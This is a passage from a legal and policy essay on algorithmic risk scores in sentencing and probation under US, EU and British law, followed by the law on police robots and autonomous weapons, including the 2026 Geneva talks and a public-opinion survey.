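Courts have since become a little stricter. In *Coble v. State* (2010), the highest criminal court in Texas found another psychiatrist's method unreliable, but let the death sentence stand. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled for a man whose own lawyer had called a psychologist who linked being black to future violence. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the law punishes people "for what they do, not who they are". The principle is good, but it is hard to reconcile with a law that requires jurors to predict what a defendant will do.

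### Risk scores at sentencing

The best-known ruling on a machine's prediction is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and taking a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial tool discussed earlier, rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

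Loomis argued that he could not check whether his COMPAS scores were accurate, because the company that owns the tool keeps its formula secret. He also argued that he had not received an individual sentence, because the scores describe groups, and he objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments, reasoning that a score adds to what a judge knows about a defendant and that leaving out sex would make the tool less accurate for both men and women. Loomis had not argued that using sex denied him equal protection, so the court did not decide that question.

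It did restrict how judges use the scores:

- A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison, or for how long.
- It may help a judge to assess whether an offender would be safe in the community, but may not settle the matter.
- The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.
- The report containing the score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, that it may be unfair to minorities, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.

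The first two restrictions are difficult to keep apart. If a judge decides that a man would not be safe in the community, the man goes to prison, so a score that influences the judgment about safety also influences the decision to imprison him. The third is hard to enforce. The trial judge said that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but he had already seen the score, and nobody could test his claim. Warnings are also a weak protection, since urging people to distrust an AI's advice did not help them judge it in the German experiments described earlier.

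The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, and state courts have dealt with the remaining questions piecemeal. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* separates the question of whether a defendant may find out how the algorithm works from whether he may see his own scores. On the second question, a Kansas appeals court ruled in *State v. Walls* (2017) that a man on probation was entitled to see his whole risk assessment, not just a summary. Michigan's Court of Appeals rejected a challenge to COMPAS in 2019. A text from the Michigan Supreme Court (2021) expressed more unease, saying that the step from using COMPAS after sentencing to using it in the sentencing decision "seems consequential". No American court has established a general right to inspect the formula.

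### What Europe bans

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act forbids using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests *solely* on profiling or on an assessment of their personality. The Act's preamble links this ban to the presumption of innocence and lists nationality, number of children, debts and type of car among the traits that should not be enough. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

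The article exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a criminal activity, provided that the assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to that activity. For example, detectives who have footage of a suspect near a burned shop and a receipt for petrol may use software to help them judge whether he was involved. The exception covers crimes that have happened or begun, so it is of little use to someone who wants to forecast a murder that nobody has planned yet.

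Whether many tools are legal will therefore depend on the word "solely". EU law defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, including his behaviour, so a score computed from criminal records is still profiling. But the Act elsewhere lists tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" through profiling as *high-risk*, which means legal but closely regulated. On the natural reading, a person must add real evidence of his own, so a probation officer who only reads a score and signs a form would not meet the requirement. It is unclear how much evidence he would have to add.

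The ban applies to predictions about people, so it doesn't cover a map that predicts where knife crime will happen. It also doesn't cover predicting who will be a *victim* of crime, which the Act treats as high-risk. A European city could therefore predict who will be shot, as researchers did in Chicago, if it met the other requirements.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Organisations that use such a system must also choose supervisors with the training and authority to do this. These duties were due to apply to crime-prediction tools from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act does not require evidence that supervisors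 catch mistakes, which Ben Green wanted agencies to produce before using an algorithm.

### When a score becomes a decision

An older law, the EU's Law Enforcement Directive (2016), covers decisions that follow from a prediction. Article 11 requires member states to forbid police and prison services from making a decision *solely* by automated means if it harms someone's legal position or significantly affects them. A state may pass a law allowing such decisions, but that law must at least give the person a right to human intervention.

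Officials could avoid this rule by having someone approve every score. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that rates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her rating, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the company could deny making a decision, the bank could say that a human made it, and the woman would have no protection from either.

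*SCHUFA* interpreted the EU's general data protection law, which does not govern police work. But Article 11 uses similar words, so a court could well apply the same reasoning to a probation service, and might then ask how often staff depart from the scores. According to the Wisconsin prison department's manual, staff can be expected to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases. If a probation service's staff disagreed with its scores in only one case in a thousand, the machine would in practice be making the decisions.

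European judges have also been less tolerant of secrecy than those in Wisconsin. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a woman who had failed an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data. If the company claimed that this would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would decide what she could see. This seems a better compromise than the one in *Loomis*, because someone independent can examine what the company wants to keep secret.

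In 2022 the same court ruled on the screening of airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. It required staff to set the criteria in advance, which rules out machine-learning systems that change them without human review. The court noted that human checks in 2018 and 2019 had found at least five in six automated matches to be wrong. Staff could catch these errors because they had information to check the matches against.

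### Preventive detention in Europe

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain as well as the EU's members, lists the only grounds on which a state may detain someone. One is that detention is reasonably necessary to prevent that person from committing an offence. In *Guzzardi v. Italy* (1980), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the offence must be concrete and specific, so this ground does not permit a general policy of detaining people who seem inclined to crime.

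In *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Danish police had acted lawfully when they held three football supporters for more than seven hours to stop a fight in Copenhagen. The detention was lawful because the police had evidence about a particular fight on a particular afternoon and released the men once the danger had passed. A forecast that a man will kill somebody within two years is less specific, because it doesn't identify a victim or a place.

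Detention after a conviction is easier to justify, but it has to follow from the sentence. A German court sentenced a man to five years in prison followed by preventive detention, which was then limited to ten years. Germany later abolished the limit and kept him detained. In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the human rights court ruled that holding him beyond the original ten years was unlawful, and that this detention was a penalty regardless of how German law classified it. American judges in *Salerno* had given more weight to Congress's intent. In *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018), however, the human rights court accepted the preventive detention of a murderer whom the authorities were treating for a mental disorder in a suitable institution. The result is close to the American rule in *Hendricks*.

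### Britain's new rule

Britain used to follow the EU's approach, which let police and probation services make a significant decision by machine only if a law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally allows them to make such decisions, as long as they tell the person and let him object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule still applies when the decision uses sensitive information such as health or ethnicity.

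The Act counts a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision can still count as automated even if an officer signed it. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. An agency may withhold the safeguards if they would, for example, hinder crime prevention or obstruct an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

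A supporter can argue that the new rule lets agencies be more honest. The old one gave them a reason to add a token human to each decision, whereas now they can admit that the machine decides and spend their money on appeals. But people now have to object for themselves, and someone who does not understand the letter or is afraid of his probation officer may never do so.

### One man under each system

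Suppose a man called Reed is on probation for an assault. A new tool uses his record to estimate that he has a 4 percent chance of killing someone within two years, one of the highest scores it has given. The probation service is considering whether to offer him treatment for his drinking, make him wear an electronic tag, or send him to prison.

| | Treatment he can refuse | Electronic tag | Prison |
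|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Allowed | Usually possible, if there are other reasons for it | Not for the score alone |
| European Union | Only if the score is not based solely on profiling | The same, and a machine may not decide alone unless a law allows it | Not for the score alone |
| Britain | Allowed | Data law lets a machine decide, with safeguards | Not for the score alone |

In the United States, *Gagnon v. Scarpelli* (1973) entitles Reed to notice of the alleged violation and a hearing before the state revokes his probation. A high score is not a violation, but it could influence the conditions of his probation, one of the uses the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved. If the police arrested him for a new violent crime, a federal judge could consider detaining him under *Salerno*, but prosecutors would need more than the score, because a 4 percent chance of homicide is far from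 clear and convincing evidence. If he were convicted of capital murder in Texas, though, the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in Barefoot's case would probably let the jury hear the score, so American law restricts predictions least when a mistake could lead to his execution.

In France or Germany, the probation service would first have to show that the tool was legal. If the tool relied solely on profiling, staff could not use it even to offer Reed treatment, because Article 5(1)(d) bans the prediction itself and not just harmful responses to it. This seems too broad, since offering help is the best use of such a forecast. But the ban has a practical justification, because a score that a social worker requests stays in the file, where a police officer can later see it.

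British law would permit the offer. If the tool used no sensitive information, data protection law would also let a machine order the tag, though sentencing law might still require a court to do it. But a tool that used health records, as the ministry's researchers did, would come under the stricter rule. To imprison Reed, Britain would have to satisfy the European Convention, but the score does not identify a specific offence. Reed would be in a weaker position if he had been released early from a prison sentence. The authorities could then recall him if his behaviour suggested that he had become more dangerous, and the original sentence would provide the legal ground for holding him.

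All three systems would respond differently if an officer learned that Reed had bought a knife and was asking where his former wife lived. The officer would then have evidence about a particular victim, and the score would hardly matter.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

These laws rest on the idea that people have an interest in having a human decide their case, but they rarely include a reason for it. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four possible reasons: humans may be more accurate, people may need a human in order to take part in the decision and hear reasons, machines may fail to treat people as individuals, and machine decisions may harm others. He argues that none of these supports a right that covers every kind of decision. Humans also make mistakes, discriminate and give reasons that aren't their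 real ones. He thinks the law should instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a *well-calibrated machine decision*.

His argument has some support from the study in which most judges did worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode it. Reed might be wise to choose a carefully built tool over an average judge. A right to good machines would also protect people who never complain, because one successful lawsuit could correct the scores of everyone in the database.

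But calibration in the statistical sense guarantees very little for any one person. A tool is calibrated if, of the people it scores at a 4 percent risk, 4 percent go on to kill. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people with this score have it only because a clerk entered someone else's conviction in their files. The tool can still be calibrated, because the 4 percent is an average over all 1,000. A tool that gave all 500,000 people in a database the same risk of 0.05 percent would also be calibrated if 0.05 percent of them went on to kill, but it would be useless for telling them apart. Huq wants the right to deal with discrimination and due process as well as calibration. Even so, someone has to find the 50 wrong files, and the people harmed by a mistake are the most likely to notice it.

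The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people need a way to challenge such decisions. This is narrower than a right to a human decision, because a machine may decide first as long as Reed can then put his case to someone with the power to change the result. He would need to know what the tool had used against him. He could then say that a conviction isn't his, or that he has stopped drinking since the last assessment. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a fact that a formula misses in 1954. A formula may accurately predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

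Huq's supporters can answer that reviewers will too often think they have found a broken leg, a fact that the tool missed, as the judges in the bail study seem to have done. They can also say that a machine could correct a wrong conviction in Reed's file faster than a human. Both points are fair, and they suggest limits on the reviewer, who could be required to name the missed fact and explain why it matters. But a human reviewer is still needed, because Reed may have an objection of a kind that the machine's designers didn't expect. He may even object to the state using this tool on him at all.

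A right to contest also helps Reed only if he can use it in time. If the service offers him treatment, he can refuse. If it makes him wear a tag, a review within a few days would probably be soon enough. He should have the hearing before it takes away his liberty for months, because nobody can give him back the time.

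## What does the law allow when a machine uses force?

There is no time to hold a hearing before stopping someone from pulling a trigger, so when a machine shoots or shocks a person, the law has to control it either beforehand, with rules on when force is permissible, or afterwards, with an investigation. Police and armies follow very different rules, but lawmakers wrote nearly all of them for humans using weapons.

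### When police may kill

The constitutional test for deadly force by American police comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). One night in 1974, 15-year-old Edward Garner took ten dollars and a purse in a burglary, and a Memphis police officer chased him to a fence. Using a flashlight, the officer could see Garner's face and hands and was "reasonably sure" that Garner was unarmed. When Garner began to climb the fence, the officer shot him in the back of the head, as Tennessee law allowed.

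The Court ruled that killing a suspect is a seizure, so the Fourth Amendment requires it to be reasonable. It said, "It is not better that all felony suspects die than that they escape."

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) are stricter. They aren't a treaty, but according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, many of their key norms are widely regarded as binding international law.

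| | *Garner* | Basic Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Probable cause to believe the suspect threatens serious physical harm; a past violent crime can be enough | Usually an imminent threat of death or serious injury; intentional killing only to protect life |
| Alternatives | Deadly force must be necessary to prevent escape | Non-violent means first, as far as possible |
| Warning | Where feasible | Clear, with time to obey, unless this is dangerous or pointless |
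| Afterwards | Not covered | Medical aid, notice to relatives, a report and independent review |

A robot could probably meet the requirement of danger when an attack is visible. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court told judges to ask what a reasonable officer would have done, not what this officer felt, so a robot doesn't fail the test merely because it has no beliefs. But courts have avoided saying how probable "probable cause" is, and an engineer has to choose a number. If a city sets its robots to shoot at 60 percent confidence, and that confidence is accurate, four in ten of the people they shoot at exactly that level will be harmless. A judge can approve an officer's decision in similar circumstances without considering such a figure.

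An officer may also shoot to protect herself. A robot has no life to protect, so a man who fires at it when nobody else is in danger is only damaging city property. In *Garner*, the Court noticed that technology can change what a rule means. The old rule let police kill any fleeing felon, but it dated from a time when nearly all felonies carried the death penalty and officers had to fight at close quarters. The rule became much harsher once officers carried handguns and could kill from a distance. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a machine that can use force without risking an officer's life.

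It is also harder to show that force was necessary when a robot used it, because a robot can wait or block a doorway where an officer could not safely do so. The Basic Principles tell governments to equip police with a range of weapons, including non-lethal ones. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to look at the events leading up to a shooting as well as the moment of danger, so an American court could consider a city's choice to give its robots only guns.

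A machine needs only a loudspeaker to give a warning, but the person has to understand it. Human Rights Watch points out that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine, which might then mistake their fear for a threat.

After a shooting, a robot could call an ambulance and hand over a complete recording. The Basic Principles also require testing anyone who uses force, and a robot is easier to test than an officer. But the Principles protect officers who refuse to use force, and this safeguard is useless if the machine cannot refuse. Because the Principles define law enforcement officials as appointed or elected officers, a court might treat the robot as a weapon and expect the person who deployed it to meet the requirements. That person would have to judge the danger and the alternatives before knowing whom the robot would meet.

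Relatives might find it easier to sue over a robot than over an officer. Garner's father sued the officer and the city. An appeals court excused the officer because he had relied on state law in good faith, but let the claim against the city proceed. American cities are liable for violations that result from their policies, but not just for employing the officer responsible. A robot's firing threshold looks much more like a city policy than one officer's bad decision does.

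### Robots that people steer

American police first killed someone with a robot in July 2016. Micah Johnson had shot and killed five officers at a rally in Dallas and was holding out in a college building. After negotiating for hours, the police sent in a remote-controlled robot. According to KFYO, it detonated a pound of C4 near Johnson, and the police chief said he had made the decision because negotiations had failed.

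People chose the target and the moment, so this was not a machine decision. The killing would probably pass the test in *Garner*, because Johnson had killed five people and was still dangerous. It is less clear whether it was "strictly unavoidable", as the Basic Principles require. More officers might have died storming the corridor, but a robot that can deliver a bomb might also be able to deliver gas. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that a grand jury declined to charge anyone. During the investigation, officials had refused to release the negotiation transcripts, so outsiders could not judge the alternatives themselves. A grand jury only decides whether to bring charges, and its decision sets no rule for other police forces.

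San Francisco tried to write such a rule. A California law, AB 481, requires police to list their military equipment and its uses (Symon, 2022). On 29 November 2022, the city's supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that allowed potentially lethal robots in extreme circumstances. In *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the police chief called the robots a last resort against mass violence.

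A week later, after protests, the supervisors banned the practice for now and sent the question back to a committee. The vote was unanimous according to Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022), but 8 to 3 according to San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now*. Both the policy and the ban concerned human-controlled robots, so keeping a human in charge did not satisfy the public.

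Rules elsewhere are patchy. Since 2020 Minnesota has forbidden police to put weapons on drones, but that ban would not cover a wheeled robot like the one in Dallas. In 2023 Massachusetts legislators proposed a wider ban on armed robots, with exceptions for the armed forces and bomb disposal. Boston Dynamics and five other manufacturers promised in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots, but their promise does not bind a police force that buys one. These measures apply whether a person or a machine decides to fire, so they would also block remote control by a person, which critics of autonomous weapons usually prefer.

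### The right to life

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, forbids states from killing people arbitrarily. The UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of this rule, *General comment No. 36* (2019), carries weight but is not binding in itself. People cannot enforce the Covenant directly in US courts.

States must take adequate measures against murders they can reasonably foresee, provided the burden is not disproportionate. This gives some support to those who would let machines decide on force, because it resembles the utilitarian premise that a state is answerable for a killing it could have prevented. But the duty to prevent murder doesn't widen the power to kill. Police may intentionally take a life only if this is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat, so they may not kill anyone because of a forecast.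 For people under a specific threat, the committee suggests milder measures: police guards, restraining orders against possible attackers and, if the threatened person agrees, protective custody.

The committee also says states should have stun weapons such as Tasers independently tested and let only trained officers use them, and only when milder measures would clearly fail. A watchbird that shocked people on its own would break this rule unless a court treated it as a trained officer's tool. A state that authorises a private company to use potentially lethal force remains responsible for that force. Florida would therefore be responsible for the drones in its schools even though the pilots work for a company in Texas.

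The committee says that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. This stops short of a ban, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapons. Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, accepts a similar burden.

Human Rights Watch doubts that anyone could ever meet the legal standard for letting a machine use force. In a 2025 report written with a Harvard Law School clinic, it argues that lethal force by police must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and that machines would struggle to meet each requirement. A machine may miss the tone of voice or expression that shows a threat isn't serious. It also has no reluctance to hurt people and can't persuade someone to surrender.

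These objections, like the argument from mercy, are strong in a stand-off but much weaker once a man is already shooting. Human Rights Watch also relies on predictions that machines will never do certain things, such as read human behaviour as well as people can.

Its case is strongest for protests. Demonstrators may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons, peaceful people stand next to violent ones, and an armed machine may frighten people away even if it never fires. The committee did adopt a flat rule here, saying in its 2020 general comment on peaceful assembly that police must never use fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force against people taking part in an assembly. A city that could lawfully use such robots on an ordinary day would have to withdraw them for a march.

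### Three rules for war

A soldier may kill a sleeping enemy fighter without warning, but a police officer may not do the same to a suspected murderer. A city can't avoid the rules for police by saying it is at war with crime. Three rules of international humanitarian law, the lawyers' term for the laws of war, matter most for autonomous weapons.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and to aim only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection while they take part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A weapon that targets the radar signature of a tank may meet this requirement fairly easily. One that targets fighters without uniforms has to classify people by what they are doing, and whether a man may lawfully be attacked can change when he raises his hands.

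*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are near a bridge, but the value of destroying the bridge depends on the commander's plan and may disappear if the enemy crosses the river somewhere else. A value the commander sets in advance may soon be out of date. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify, and commanders can disagree.

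*Precaution* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to protect civilians. They must check the target, choose the least harmful method, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. This rule is the hardest to follow with an autonomous weapon because the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, as Anews, a Turkish news channel, explains. She must still judge every attack it might make, which is possible if the weapon guards a ship against missiles for an hour, but hardly possible if it searches a city for men to attack for a week. Whether an autonomous weapon is lawful therefore depends heavily on how long it runs, how large an area it covers and what kind of target it attacks.

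The United States added its own rules in 2012 with Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The department updated the directive in January 2023, according to *Warfare* (2026). The updated version requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each attack, and what is appropriate may vary with the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Some defensive weapons supervised by an operator are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. The directive also requires realistic testing, which would be a sensible condition for police robots too. But it doesn't apply to police, and the department can change it without asking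 Congress.

### A ban on weapons that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty with firmer limits. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control, and to set limits on the others, such as where and for how long they can operate.

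Under the ICRC's proposal, a ship could still have a gun that shoots down missiles on its own, but an army could not release a drone that picks out soldiers by their shape or body heat. The line is simple to state and falls roughly where it becomes difficult to tell combatants from civilians. It also reflects the argument from dignity. But an autonomous weapon that attacks tanks also kills the people inside them, and the ban would cover a weapon that targeted people even if it harmed fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

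The proposal would also leave out programs that only mark targets, like Israel's Lavender. Human Rights Watch accepts that such a program is not an autonomous weapon, because a human still approves each attack. If that approval is a formality, the distinction may make little difference to the people the program marks.

Opponents of a new treaty say that existing law is enough. A weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters is already illegal, whether a person or a machine aims it. Over 170 states have joined a 1977 treaty that requires them to check whether new weapons comply with the law. *Warfare* adds that it is difficult to regulate a technology that may look very different in five years. The paper lists Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries that did not join early calls for a ban.

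This view is reasonable for machines that are plainly indiscriminate, because a new treaty would only ban what is already illegal. It is less convincing for a weapon that recognises fighters correctly nine times in ten. The existing rules don't set a minimum accuracy or specify how much a human must know before switching the weapon on. Each government decides both for its own weapons, usually in secret.

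### The 2026 talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November.

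Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews, though the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

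Stop Killer Robots counted over 95 governments that supported a treaty during the conference, and 163 had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most support.

Supporters of a treaty could go to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. Governments frustrated by the need for consensus have negotiated elsewhere before, producing the treaties against landmines (1997) and cluster bombs (2008). The United States and Russia joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them might still make such weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind two of the countries most able to build them.

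Even a binding protocol might not affect the police, because the convention governs armed conflict. Many police forces legally use weapons that armies may not use against enemy soldiers, such as tear gas and expanding bullets. Human Rights Watch therefore wants a treaty that also covers law enforcement. The official name of the talks refers only to "lethal" autonomous weapons, and Privacy International (2026) records the objection that this word limits scrutiny of the weapons. The rules could leave out machines that only stun people.

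### What the public conscience says

Until there is a treaty, opponents can appeal to the *Martens clause*, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. In its modern form, the clause keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Campaigners argue that if the public finds killing by machine abhorrent, that is a legal reason against the weapons.

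Lawyers disagree about how much legal force the Martens Clause has. Some think the clause alone can make a weapon illegal. Others treat it as a guide to unclear rules, or as a reminder that a practice isn't lawful just because no treaty forbids it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. Yet in the same opinion the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival was at stake. The clause alone is therefore unlikely to settle whether a machine may decide to use force.

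Public opinion is also uncertain. In January 2026, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

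The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country. Support fell more when the human was removed from a lethal use than from a non-lethal one. But the autonomous system's average rating was below the neutral point of 4 in only one of the nine countries, Britain, where it was 3.89.

Moral objections to machines making life-and-death decisions were almost unrelated to people's overall support for military AI. They predicted lower support for the autonomous system, but a belief that AI benefits society predicted higher support about four times as strongly. Views about the system may therefore partly reflect how people feel about AI in general, which seems a poor basis for a rule of international law.

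Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's wording probably made the weapon sound more acceptable because it described a defensive system. The wording also mentioned "enemy units", which could mean vehicles, so the survey did not directly test support for the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. It left out Ukraine, Russia, Israel and most of the world's poorer countries.

The respondents were not asked about police robots, or told how many more or fewer civilians the machine would kill than soldiers would. Jungherr and colleagues cite earlier research in which some people opposed autonomous weapons on principle, while others' opposition depended on how well the weapons would work. A survey that gave respondents those figures could show how many people would still object to a machine that killed fewer civilians.
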